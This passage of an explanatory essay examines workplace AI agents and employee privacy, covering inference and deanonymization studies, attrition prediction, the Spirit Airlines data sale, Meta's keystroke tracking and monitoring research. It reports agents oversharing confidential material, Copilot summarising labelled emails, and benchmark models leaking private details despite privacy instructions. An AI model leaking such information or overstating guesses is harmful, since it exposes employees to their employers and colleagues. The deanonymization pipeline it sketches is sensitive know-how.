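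Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, told John that he had seen many cases of agents giving employees important information they should not have had. He sells protection against this, so his "many" deserves some caution. His diagnosis agrees with Korn Ferry's, though. Designers of permission systems assumed that "adding enough friction would deter overly curious humans", but agents don't get tired.

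Oversharing can help employees as well as employers. In the comic sketch that prompted John's article, an employee asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February. Real employees could find layoff plans the same way, but they would risk more than a curious manager does, because the firm typically keeps their questions and can discipline them for asking.

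A confidentiality label is supposed to keep a document out of an assistant's answers even when the user can open it. In early 2026, an error let Copilot Chat summarise emails with these labels, although the affected firms had set up data loss prevention rules to stop it. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the error was discovered on 21 January 2026 and that Microsoft has deployed a fix. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that the error was in the chat's "work tab".

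The error affected users' own Sent and Drafts folders, so it did not open one person's mail to another. But sent emails often quote the messages they answer, so Copilot could probably read other people's confidential words too. Copilot also saves its answers, so a summary of a labelled email could have left a second copy of confidential material there. An employee who relied on the label could not have known that it had stopped working.

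### What models can infer from text

The best-known study of how well language models infer personal facts from text is dated, but later work still builds on it. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. They read the comments and recorded what they could tell about each writer's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They then gave nine language models only the comments and asked for the same facts.

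GPT-4, the best of the nine models, matched the human answer 85.5% of the time on its first guess and 95.2% when it had three guesses. It was nearly always right about sex and right about income 62.5% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The models made their inferences at about a hundredth of the cost of the human readers and in less than a two-hundredth of the time.

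Removing names and places from the text gave only limited protection. After commercial software had deleted every location it detected, GPT-4 still got the writer's location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%. Deletion worked best where people had stated the fact directly and did little in the hardest cases, where the clue lay in slang or habits. An employer's promise to strip names from messages before an agent analyses them therefore protects employees less than it seems to.

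The 85% figure does not apply well to Ana's office. Her employer's personnel files already contain most of the facts the study tested, and the study did not test facts the employer lacks, such as whether she is pregnant or wants to leave. The researchers also scored the models only on facts that a human reader had been fairly sure of, so the result shows how often a model finds something that is there, not how often it makes something up about people who have revealed nothing.

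Chen and colleagues provide some evidence of how often an agent makes things up. Thirty academics agreed to let the agent profile them, starting from only a name and an employer. Human experts found about 15 facts on each person in 18 minutes, all of them correct. The agent found about 96 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, of which 93% were correct, and about 101 with GPT-4.1, of which 79% were correct. That is roughly seven false statements about each person with Gemini and 21 with GPT-4.1. The percentages also cover plain facts such as university affiliations, so they probably overstate how accurate the agent's inferences are. The researchers chose academics because they leave unusually tidy public records.

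Chen and colleagues also asked 60 people how invasive different kinds of profiling felt. They rated a conclusion pieced together from several sources as more invasive than one drawn from a single text, which supports Solove's view that aggregation is a harm of its own. The respondents disagreed widely about whether looking up public information invades privacy at all, so people seem to object more to the finished profile than to any of the steps that produce it.

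Inference can also undo anonymity. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the writing of pseudonymous users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and it identified many of them with high precision. They also built a method for matching the same people's writing across two collections of text. A model extracts clues to identity from each writer's text, a search by meaning finds likely matches, and a model checks the best candidates. They conclude that the "practical obscurity protecting pseudonymous users online no longer holds".

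A firm that runs an anonymous staff survey with comment boxes and also keeps a Slack archive has two collections of writing that a model could try to match. A two-line comment gives the model much less text to compare than a forum history does, but the model has only 1,000 possible writers to choose from, and perhaps a dozen if the survey reports results by team. A firm should try to match such comments to their writers before promising staff that they are anonymous.

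There is still little research on this kind of inference. *Position* (2025), which argues that work on AI and privacy focuses too much on what models memorise, found that only 5.8% of the published work it reviewed dealt with inferring people's attributes. Much of that concerned older techniques. Office messages also differ from forum posts, because colleagues leave out what they both know and write partly for their bosses. This could make inference harder, though it could be easier for an agent that can read both sides of every conversation.

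### What email style predicted about leaving

The closest study of real office email predates language models of this kind. In *Enculturation Trajectories*, Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2018) used 10.24 million internal emails that 601 employees of an American technology firm exchanged between 2009 and 2014 to study whether people who come to write like their colleagues do better in their jobs.

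The researchers used a dictionary that sorts words into 64 categories, such as pronouns, negations and swear words. For each employee and month, they compared the mix of categories in the emails the person sent with the mix in the emails the person received. Their measure of cultural fit is:

fit = −log JS(O, I)

O is the mix in outgoing mail and I the mix in incoming mail. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when the two are identical and rises towards one as they diverge. A higher score means less divergence, so the person writes more like the people they write to. Alignment was strongest in swearing.

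Employees the firm later dismissed had fitted in poorly from the start. An employee with very low fit had a 46% chance of dismissal within three years, four times that of an employee with average fit. Employees who later resigned started with fit much like that of those who stayed, but their fit rose, peaked about halfway through their time at the firm, and then declined. The measure did not use anything they had said about their plans, so Ana could not have escaped it by keeping quiet about the recruiter.

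The researchers could locate the halfway point only because they already knew when each person had left, so this is not yet a method for spotting people who are about to resign. A manager watching Ana's score fall in real time would not know whether she was about to leave or had joined a project with people who swear less. The curves are also averages over groups at a single firm. How quickly newcomers adapted in their first six months predicted dismissal but did not reliably predict resignation, although that analysis included only 56 resignations and could have missed an effect.

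It is also uncertain what the style of an email reflects. *Two-Sided Cultural Fit*, a study of emails and surveys from a midsized technology firm, distinguishes sharing an organisation's values from understanding its norms. It links shared values to whether people choose to leave, and the understanding of norms to whether they write like their peers. If that is right, Ana's style would be a better guide to how well she understands the office's norms than to whether she means to stay.

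After their software had processed the emails, the researchers deleted the text and all identifying details. An employer trying to predict who will resign would need to keep the names.

### How a good test accuses the wrong people

Suppose somebody does build a reliable test of who plans to leave. At Ana's firm, 50 of the 1,000 staff plan to leave, and the test flags 90% of them and clears 90% of everyone else. It then flags 45 people who plan to leave and 95 who don't, so 32% of the 140 names on the manager's list are correct.

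The test performs this badly because stayers outnumber leavers by 19 to one, so wrongly flagging a small share of stayers produces more names than correctly flagging a large share of leavers. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Share of staff planning to leave | Accuracy both ways | Leavers flagged | Stayers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
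| 5% | 90% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 90% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 20% | 90% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 99% | about 50 | about 10 | 84% |

Published accuracy figures for predicting who will quit are easy to misread. *Can Large Language Model Predict Employee Attrition?* (Ma, 2024) reports a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.91 for a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on an IBM dataset of personnel records, not messages. Recall is the share of leavers that the model caught, and precision is the share of its flags that were right. Recall may carry over to another firm with similar staff, but precision will not unless the same proportion of people are leaving there. If the proportion is much lower, a vendor could quote the 91% figure truthfully even though most of the people its model flags are staying.

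If the test were run every month and its errors were independent from month to month, 72% of the people who are staying would be wrongly flagged at least once in a year. More likely, it would flag the same people each month because of how they write, and a manager may mistake the repeated flags for confirmation.

A language model that reads what messages say can do better than a test based on style. If Ana's reply to the recruiter accepts an interview, the model can tell that she is at least looking. But most people who plan to leave don't write about it from a work address, so the agent has to guess from weaker signs, as in SurveilBench's private scenarios. An agent that names six people likely to leave may therefore have direct evidence about one and be guessing about the other five, and its summary can easily present all six with the same confidence.

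How much a false flag matters depends on what the firm does with it. If the manager offers everyone on the list a pay rise, the 95 people flagged by mistake get one too. If he passes them over for training because he expects them to leave, some of them will then leave, and the test will seem to have been right about them.

### Could the employer always read everything?

Defenders of these tools can say that nothing has changed in principle, because the firm owns the mailboxes, its administrators could always open them, and most staff know it. This is nearly right for someone the firm already suspected, since the firm could have spent the six weeks or run the keyword search.

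Employers could always read everyone else's messages only in the sense that CBS could always have searched every courthouse in the country for a person's criminal record. The justices' argument about cost also applies here, since a firm would be unlikely to pay for an agent to find what it could already easily find itself. The claim that employers could always read the messages doesn't apply to inferences, because an agent can draw conclusions that nobody wrote down. Before software could do it, no manager compared each employee's pronouns with those of their colleagues every month.

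The same case also gives the employer some support. It stopped the FBI from giving the rap sheet to outsiders, but left the bureau free to compile such sheets and share them with police forces and certain licensing bodies. An employer is more like the FBI than like CBS, since it already holds the messages. By analogy, the ruling better supports limiting who inside the firm can get a compiled answer about Ana than forbidding the firm to compile one.

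Obscurity has also protected people who did not deserve it. A manager who harasses his staff in direct messages is hidden among thirty million unread messages just as Ana is, and some victims never complain. An agent that searched the whole firm's messages for harassment might find cases that no one has reported. But if ten of the firm's 1,000 employees are harassers and the agent is 90% accurate, it will flag nine of them along with 99 innocent people. An investigator would then have to read the private messages of all 108 to find out who the harassers were.

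## Messages that reach new recipients and new uses

Messages that are easy to find are also easy to pass on, both to people the writer never had in mind and to companies that want them for an unrelated purpose. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory for judging such transfers, called contextual integrity, in a 2004 law review article and then in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She holds that every setting, such as a clinic or a friendship, has norms about who may tell what to whom. In her view, whether sharing information violates someone's privacy depends on whether it breaks those norms, not on how many people learn it.

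Nissenbaum describes any flow of information by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person it is about), the type of information and the transmission principle (the condition under which it is shared, such as confidentiality, sale or legal compulsion). A patient who tells her doctor how much she drinks expects him to tell a specialist but not her employer. Telling the employer would break the norm even if only the recipient changed.

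The table shows how news of Ana's pregnancy reaches her manager through the staffing agent. The last row shows the ordinary case, in which Ana tells him herself some weeks later.

| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Type of information | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana emails Ben | Ana | Ben | Ana | Personal news | In confidence |
| The agent reads the email | The firm's mail system | The agent | Ana | Text of a message | Automatic, as for all mail |
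| The agent answers the manager | The firm, through its agent | The manager | Ana | Forecast of who will need cover | On request, without Ana's knowledge |
| Ana tells the manager | Ana | The manager | Ana | Notice of leave | When she chooses, to arrange her leave |

The last two rows would be hard to distinguish using an account of privacy based only on who knows what, because the manager learns the same fact about Ana in both. When Ana tells him, she chooses the moment, perhaps after a promotion decision, and knows that he knows, whereas the agent tells him early and without her knowledge.

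It is less clear whether the agent reading the email counts as part of the mail system or as a new recipient. Contextual integrity does not settle this, but it makes the question less urgent than Posner's argument did. If the agent uses the email to help Ben reply, the news stays between two friends, but if it uses the email to answer the manager, the news reaches someone Ana did not choose, even if the agent itself is not a recipient.

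Marc Benioff's question about what upsets his employees is a milder case. By Salesforce's account, the answer came only from public channels, which he could already read, so the sender, recipient and subject were the same as before. But employees had written separate remarks about particular problems, and he received a summary of their complaints. Someone who complains in a company-wide channel can hardly object if the chief executive reads the complaint, and may even want him to. A summary that named the complainers would be harder to defend, since people who complain in front of colleagues don't usually expect their remarks to be compiled into a record of their morale.

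The theory depends on established norms, and offices have no settled ones for agents. It could also favour whatever people are used to. Nissenbaum therefore treats a new flow that breaks established norms as suspect unless someone can show that it serves the purposes and values of the setting better than the old arrangement. An investigator who reads direct messages after a harassment complaint has a good reason to break the norm that such messages stay between two people. Ana's manager has a real purpose too, but he could ask his team about their plans.

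A harder problem is that employers help set the norms. If a firm announces that agents read everything, staff may come to expect it within a few years, and the practice would then pass a test based on their expectations. The theory would have to rely instead on the purposes of the workplace, which employers and staff do not agree on.

### The Spirit Airlines sale

An employer can also keep the messages together but use them for a new purpose. European law restricts this through purpose limitation, a rule against reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. The United States has no general federal equivalent, and the largest test so far took place in a New York bankruptcy court.

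Spirit Airlines, a low-cost American carrier, stopped flying on 2 May 2026 after a steep rise in fuel prices, and about 17,000 people lost their jobs. *AI Companies Find Value in Bankrupt Companies*, by the lawyers Lowenthal and Black (2026), lists what the company put up for sale, including landing slots, hangars and flight simulators. The last category, "other intangible assets", turned out to include the airline's internal data. On 14 August Google won an auction for the data with a bid of $10 million. Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI developers, became the reserve buyer at $7.5 million.

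PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site that reviewed the court filings, lists the contents of the lot. It contained 100 million emails from 80,000 accounts, going back to 2018, and 500 million records from Teams, Microsoft's chat service. It also included documents, software code, flight and maintenance records, 3.4 million payroll records, 148,018 tax forms and files on 175,658 employees, the oldest from 1986. Spirit held back its 97.5 million customer profiles but reserved the right to sell a customer list to travel and hospitality companies.

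If Google had bought only the messages, it would have paid about 1.7 cents for each. At that price, a year of messages from Ana's firm would sell for $500,000, more than 18 times the cost of having a model read them. Google must have paid less than 1.7 cents per message, since it also got the code and the flight records, but a bankrupt company in a hurry is unlikely to get the best price.

Google said it would receive no personal information, as Hong (2026) reported in *‘Adding insult to injury’*. It relied on de-identification, in which a contractor removes or alters information that identifies people before the buyer gets the files. The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* describes the August terms for this work. The title slightly overstates Google's role in the choice, because the contractor had to be "acceptable to or designated by" Google,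 so Spirit could also have proposed one. But Google paid the contractor and could comment on its methods, which made the arrangement a weak protection for people against Google.

The contractor also had to preserve "referential integrity across the data set", which means keeping the links between records. If the software replaces a worker's name with Person 4,117, it must use the same label in her emails, help-desk tickets and payslips. AI developers want these links because they show how a piece of work went from a complaint to a discussion to a fix. The links also make people easier to identify, since every record about Person 4,117 narrows down who she can be. A flight attendant who complained on Teams about one delayed flight was one of perhaps four or five people working in that cabin, and another message or two could show which one.

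### What the union won

The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA objected that the privacy terms were "consumer-facing" while most of the sensitive data concerned employees. The August agreement excluded consumer information and anything else that counts as personal data under applicable law, so employees got only the protection the law already gave them. For example, Spirit withheld passengers' disability requests but included its employees' tax forms.

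The union asked the court to exclude everything about flight attendants from the sale, according to AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit's Data to Google*. It told the court that it did not want to keep the bankrupt company from making money from its other data. Its president, Sara Nelson, said in a statement published by CWA, the parent union, "We did not and do not consent." The court postponed its hearing, and 121 members of Congress criticised the deal.

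Google accepted new terms in November. *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data* (Vasile, 2026) reports that the sale now excludes medical files, drug and alcohol test results, performance reviews, payroll information and grievance filings. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that safety and disciplinary records and identity documents are also excluded. The union also helps choose an independent assessor to review the de-identified data. The assessor must examine the contractor's estimate of the risk that someone could identify passengers or employees before the contractor can certify its work, according to Airways' *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*. Google must keep the data confidential and may not knowingly identify anyone in it.

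Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google* reports that other unions also dropped their objections. On 17 November Judge Sean Lane approved the sale, finding that the de-identification procedures complied with data protection law.

The union won a lot, since Google no longer gets personnel and payroll files, the easiest records to tie to a name. But it still gets the emails and chats, where people also discuss illness, pay and grievances. The airline can easily leave out a medical file because it knows which system holds it, but a person or model has to search 600 million messages to find and remove a sentence about an illness. Under the November terms, the remaining records also stay linked to one another.

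Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that whenever someone copies, licenses or breaches a dataset like this, "someone always finds an opening to connect all the data points". He sells privacy products, and "always" is too strong. But Lermen and colleagues matched pseudonymous writers to their other writing, which suggests that the risk is real. The privacy lawyer Alan Chapell pointed out that Google itself has resisted sharing search data with rivals on the ground that truly anonymising it is close to impossible. In July 2026, European regulators adopted a stricter test of anonymity, which data can fail if it allows a specific conclusion about an individual, even without links to outside sources. The Spirit contractor has to meet Californian and federal health standards instead.

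### The market for work files

Google wants Spirit Airlines' old email because AI developers have run short of examples of office work. Web text is mostly finished documents, whereas an archive like Spirit's shows people dividing up a task, making mistakes and fixing them. Lowenthal and Black describe such data as "essentially valueless several years ago".

The Next Web, citing Business Insider, reports that Mercor bid $5.2 million for the data after de-identification, then offered $7 million if it could take the raw files and clean them itself. Mercor may have been able to clean them more cheaply than a contractor. The higher offer also fits the simpler explanation that data is worth more before anyone removes identifying details, which gives a buyer a reason to want light cleaning.

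*AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*, an extract from a WIRED article on the website of the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), calls the demand for such files a "gold rush". According to the extract, nearly all the data companies keep identifying information out of AI models, but EPIC's general counsel doubts that anonymising can fully solve the privacy problem.

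EPIC's brief to the Spirit court argued that if employers can sell worker data, they will have a reason to collect as much as possible and "store it indefinitely", according to a Seattle Times passage quoted in EPIC's *Companies are selling worker data to train AI*. That matters for Ana even if her firm never sells any data, because her manager's agent can search only what the firm has kept. The incentive looks modest for a healthy company. If Ana's firm spends $50 million a year on staff, selling a year of messages at Spirit's price would bring in at most 1% of that. But storage is cheap, so even a small incentive would be enough to make a firm drop a plan to delete old chats.

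### Training AI on one's own staff

An employer can put records of its workers' activity to new uses without selling them. In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots, which it wanted to use to teach AI agents how people use computers, as Roytburg (2026) reported, citing Reuters. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, telling staff that "there is no opt out on your work provided laptop". The software could record employees' activity in Gmail, and Bosworth suggested that anyone worried about this should avoid checking personal email at work. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people.

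Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews. In Nissenbaum's terms, this is a reasonable transmission principle, but Meta also controlled the data and could change its mind. Meta also struggled to secure the data. Outlook Business reports that Meta discovered a security flaw on 18 June, that a fix four hours later failed to block access to sensitive data, and that Meta suspended the programme. Stephane Kasriel, the vice president in charge, said it would resume only when Meta was confident in its controls, and that Meta had already gathered enough data to judge the tool's long-term value.

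By then, Meta had responded to weeks of employee protest by letting staff pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time and letting a smaller group opt out (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*). Platformer reports that privacy law and worker protections in Europe prevent Meta from running the programme there at all.

### Washington's bill

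Lawmakers in Washington State have responded by proposing a Worker Data Privacy Act. *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on the Seattle Times, reports that the bill would restrict employers from selling or transferring data about their workers for AI training, including de-identified records. Its sponsor, Mary Fosse, says current state law lets an employer treat workers' emails and Slack messages "essentially like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs".

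The bill's most important feature is that its ban covers de-identified records, because a ban that exempted them would have allowed the Spirit sale. Workers also wouldn't have to judge whether a contractor had removed identifying details well enough. Unless lawmakers add exceptions, though, the ban would block some harmless uses, such as research on truly anonymous records.

The bill's chances are uncertain. More than 20 states have adopted privacy laws based on a bill first introduced in Washington in 2019, but Washington still has not passed one (Kaste, 2026, *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation*). An earlier Washington bill to limit electronic monitoring of employees failed to pass the state House in 2025, and legislators brought it back in 2026, according to the law firm Williams Kastner (2026). As Wilkins describes it, the new bill concerns selling data and training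 models, so it would not stop a manager from asking his own firm's agent which employees are pregnant.

### Whether the employer owns the messages

Spirit warranted in the sale agreement that it owned the data and had the authority to sell it. There are good reasons for this view. An employer pays for the accounts and the time people spend writing in them, needs the records after those people leave, and may have to produce them in a lawsuit. In a bankruptcy, the proceeds also help pay creditors. Nelson says Spirit still owes its flight attendants for vacation and sick leave, so the union's members had some interest in a high price.

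But owning a record does not settle what the owner may do with the information in it. A clinic may own its patients' files, but nobody thinks that lets it sell them to the patients' employers. Spirit likewise owned its customer profiles and left them out of the sale. The Next Web wrote that the staff signed "employment contracts, not data licences". The ownership argument is strongest for messages that are plainly work, such as a maintenance report. It is much weaker for Ana's news to Ben, which the firm has only because she used its server, and weaker still for a message from Ben's sister, who has never worked there.

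A better defence of the sale is based on harm rather than ownership. Google presumably wants to learn how airline staff handle delays, not about any particular flight attendant. If the de-identification holds, nobody who could fire or embarrass her learns anything about her. Ana has more to fear from her manager learning one fact through the staffing agent than from the sale of the whole archive to a stranger. Contextual integrity handles this comparison badly because it identifies information flows that break norms but doesn't rank them by the harm they cause.

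That defence covers only harm to individuals. Lowenthal and Black point out that feeding companies' private data to AI could speed up the automation of white-collar jobs. A model trained on workers' emails could learn to do their jobs even if their names were removed.

### Narrow permissions and agents that respect context

Firms can also limit the agents, most simply by giving them less to read. A staffing agent that sees only approved leave and project dates can plan for the spring without opening anyone's email, and it will learn of Ana's leave when she applies for it. This prevents most accidents but makes agents less useful, since one that can't read the team's messages can't tell somebody back from holiday what the team decided. An agent that can read calendars may also still infer private information from a series of morning appointments.

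An agent with broad access has to recognise for itself that Ana's news should not go to her manager. *PrivacyLens* (2024), a benchmark by Shao and colleagues, tests this ability using scenarios that describe information flows in roughly Nissenbaum's terms. The researchers asked language models whether sharing a piece of information would be acceptable, then gave them a task, such as writing an email, in which they might share it. The models did better at answering the question than at acting on the answer. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%. Both models are old, and newer ones may well do better, but the gap is still a reason to test what an agent sends as well as what it says about privacy.

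The agent's good judgement also protects Ana only while her employer wants it to. Jeong and colleagues found that a simple system prompt can override it.

### Logs that workers can read

A log that showed Ana who had asked an agent about her might make her manager hesitate to ask, and it would give her evidence if he later passed her over, but he would still know what the agent had told him.

Such a log would be hard to design because it would have to cover every message about Ana. A list of who has opened her files would miss the copy of her email in Ben's mailbox. The software would have to work out whom each message concerns, and the result would itself be a file on Ana. Broad questions cause another difficulty. When the manager asks who may need cover, the agent might search the whole team's mail, and every engineer would get an entry. If ordinary searches do this several times a day,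 people will soon stop reading the log.

Some searches must stay secret temporarily, such as those in a harassment investigation, where the suspect could learn of the search from the log. Delaying disclosure for a few months would solve this, provided someone outside the investigation checks how often managers request a delay.

### How group averages give people away

Some employers promise to look only at results for groups, and never for groups below a minimum size, such as five. Suppose an agent scores each engineer's mood from 0 to 10 based on their messages, and Ana's manager can see only averages. He asks for the average of his team of ten, which is 6.0. Then he asks for the average of the nine who are not taking leave in the spring, which is 6.4. Both groups are well above the minimum, but he can now work out Ana's score:

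- The ten scores add up to 10 × 6.0 = 60.
- The nine scores without Ana's add up to 9 × 6.4 = 57.6.
- Ana's score is 60 − 57.6 = 2.4.

A dashboard that reports monthly averages can reveal one person's score even if nobody set out to learn it. When that person leaves the team and nobody else's score changes, a manager who knows the team's size can work out the score from the averages before and after.

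The firm could round the averages to whole numbers. Both would then be 6 and would reveal almost nothing about Ana, but the manager would also miss most real changes in the team's mood. The firm could instead refuse any question about a group that differs by fewer than five people from the group in an earlier question. That would block this calculation, but the system would have to remember every question, and managers could pool their answers.

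A more reliable method is to add random noise to each average. Differential privacy, the standard version of this idea, guarantees that changing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. The firm chooses ε, and a smaller value means more privacy and more noise. For an average of n scores between 0 and 10, the most common form of noise has a standard deviation of:

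√2 × 10 / (n × ε)

With ε = 1, the noise is about 1.4 points for a team of ten, which would hide the difference between 6.0 and 6.4. For the whole firm of 1,000 it is 0.014, too small to matter. The firm could therefore learn how its staff feel overall, while the manager would learn almost nothing about his own team. Because noise averages out over repeated questions, the system would also have to limit how many he can ask.

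None of this works for written summaries, which are what agents mostly produce. If an agent tells a manager that one of his ten engineers is worried about pay during parental leave, there is no average to make less precise. The flight attendants' union similarly worried that a buyer could still reconstruct facts about "small identifiable groups" from Spirit's data.

### Who can change the settings

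Permissions protect Ana from her colleagues, and from her manager as long as her employer refuses to give him more access, but they don't protect her from her employer. They keep Ben out of her mailbox because he cannot change them. Her employer can widen the staffing agent's access, lower the minimum group size, raise ε or turn off her view of the log, and she might never know. Even without changing any of these settings, it can search her mail with its compliance tools.

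Encryption with keys that only employees hold would restrict the firm as well. Few firms are likely to choose it, because they must be able to produce messages for courts and regulators, and because an agent could not read the messages either. The alternative is to give someone outside the firm control over changes to the settings. The independent assessor gave Spirit's former staff something like this, but Spirit needed a judge's approval to sell, which gave the union a chance to object. A firm that uses an agent on its own archive needs nobody's approval unless a law or a union agreement requires it.

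## Algorithmic management and the research on monitored workers

Psychologists were studying monitored workers decades before employers could query AI agents. Much of their research took place in call centres and focused on how fast people worked rather than what they wrote to one another. It is still the best evidence on how people react when their employer monitors them, and parts of it contradict claims made by both sellers and critics of monitoring.

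The different kinds of study support different conclusions. Case studies can show how a firm controls people through software, but not how many firms do it. Surveys can show that monitored workers feel more stress than other workers, though their jobs may have been more stressful anyway. Laboratory experiments can establish cause and effect, but they usually last a few minutes and often use students as the workers. Opinion polls record what people say they would accept before they have experienced it.

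### Six ways to control workers through software

The idea of algorithmic management grew out of research on ride-hailing drivers. *Algorithmic Management*, a review of the concept, traces it to a 2015 study by Lee and colleagues. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) introduced a framework that other researchers have since cited more than 1,000 times. It builds on Richard Edwards's 1979 argument that employers direct work, evaluate it and discipline workers, while workers resist. Machine speed directs much of the work on an assembly line, while job descriptions and rules do so in a large office. Kellogg and colleagues reviewed studies of firms that use algorithms and found two methods for each of Edwards's three tasks.

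The table matches each method with something the staffing agent could do at Ana's firm if it had access to every mailbox. Employers use recommending and restricting to direct work, recording and rating to evaluate it, and replacing and rewarding to discipline workers.

| Method | Example from Kellogg and colleagues | What the staffing agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending | Uber nudged drivers to go home after three passengers in a row felt unsafe | Tell Ana which emails to answer first and draft the replies |
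| Restricting | Upwork's chat software warned freelancers who typed words such as "Skype" or "email" | Hold back a message in which Ana compares salaries |
| Recording | Organisations analysed the mood of team chats | Report each week on what the engineers complain about |
| Rating | A consulting firm labelled some staff "high-flight risk" | Rank the engineers by how likely each is to resign |
| Replacing | Ride-hailing platforms cut off drivers with low ratings | List the people whose work others could take over |
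| Rewarding | Employers borrowed from game design to reward compliance at once | Propose a bonus for whoever gets the most thanks from colleagues |

In 2020, Kellogg and colleagues already described software that monitored email and chat "in real time to assess employee mood, productivity, and turnover intent". They cited an earlier paper by Goldberg, Srivastava and others, from the group that later linked email style to dismissal. Firms used to need a separate product for each of the six methods in this scheme. An agent that can read, write and send messages can attempt all six, and a firm can switch between them by giving it a new instruction.

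One of their cases shows how quickly the methods can overlap. A telecommunications company gave its salespeople software that recommended which customers to approach. The salespeople could not see the basis for the recommendations and often disagreed with them. Because they were paid on commission, they pretended to comply and followed their own judgment. The company eventually fired many of them for not following the software's advice.

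The framework has two limits when applied to an office. It sorts cases that researchers had already found interesting, so it doesn't show how common they are. Many of the cases also come from platforms such as Uber and Upwork, where the software is the closest thing a worker has to a boss. Ana, by contrast, has a manager who knows her, and he might see that the agent has misread a joke or use its answer to confirm something he already believed about her.

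### Stress, satisfaction, performance and misconduct

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. It combined 63 studies with 70 separate samples of workers or volunteers. The oldest dates from 1986, and half date from 2009 or earlier.

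The table gives the average correlation between monitoring and four outcomes. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no link. "Spread" is the estimated standard deviation of the true effect across studies.

| Outcome | Samples | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 | 0.14 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 0.18 |
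| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Misconduct | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 0.16 |

These effects are small. If a firm monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would put roughly 55 in 100 of the monitored workers in the more stressed half of the firm, against 45 in 100 of the others. But the effects vary between settings by more than their average size, so "monitoring is slightly stressful" is a fair summary of the research that doesn't describe most workplaces well. If the true effects follow a bell curve, monitoring went with lower stress in about a quarter of settings, and its correlation with stress was above 0.29 in about a sixth.

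Siegel and colleagues found no gain in performance from monitoring, in either the quantity or the quality of people's work. They had expected one, since standard economic theory predicts that employers who can see what people do can reward effort and punish loafing, and an earlier meta-analysis had found a gain. The result gives little support for using monitoring to make people work harder.

The association between monitoring and more misconduct is also awkward for employers, who monitor partly to catch misconduct. Workers reported their own or their co-workers' misconduct, which included loafing online and working less than agreed. One explanation is that workers who feel distrusted retaliate by behaving worse. Another is that firms with more misconduct install more monitoring. All but one of the misconduct studies took place in workplaces without laboratory controls, so they can't distinguish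 between these explanations.

#### Why the laboratory and the workplace disagree

The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.00 in laboratory studies and 0.16 in workplaces. Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies probably underestimate the real effect. In one of them, for example, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which is too short a time to make them fear for their jobs.

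The workplace figure may be too high, though. Most of the field studies compared monitored workers with unmonitored ones, or asked people how much their employer watched them and how stressed they felt. Many of these workers were in call centres, where monitoring is heavy and the work would be tiring even without it. Only three studies in the collection randomly assigned monitoring or its conditions in a real workplace. The true average effect on stress could lie anywhere between the two figures.

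Monitoring looks much worse for workers when it gives them feedback. Systems that gave feedback had a correlation of 0.27 with stress and −0.31 with satisfaction, compared with −0.02 and −0.10 for systems that gave none. Performance targets also went with lower satisfaction, at −0.25 against −0.08, but those two estimates are so imprecise that the difference may be chance. The feedback comparison was exploratory, as Siegel and colleagues had not committed to it before seeing the data. It still fits the experience of Lannie Duong, a pharmacist whose story appears in ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026). Her clinic timed her calls and appointments, then asked in her evaluations why she took so long. She described feeling "not trusted, not appreciated, almost completely hopeless".

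The staffing agent at Ana's firm gives her no feedback. Going by the feedback comparison alone, it should hardly stress her at all.

### Would people rather have a machine or a person watch them?

Two sets of experiments give opposite answers to this question, and both are careful pieces of work.

#### The case against the machine

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments. In two of them, students met on Zoom to think up ideas for a theme park. Some learned that a research assistant would monitor and evaluate them, and others that an artificial intelligence would. After three minutes, every group received a message that they weren't coming up with enough ideas. Each student then worked alone for five minutes on attractions for the park.

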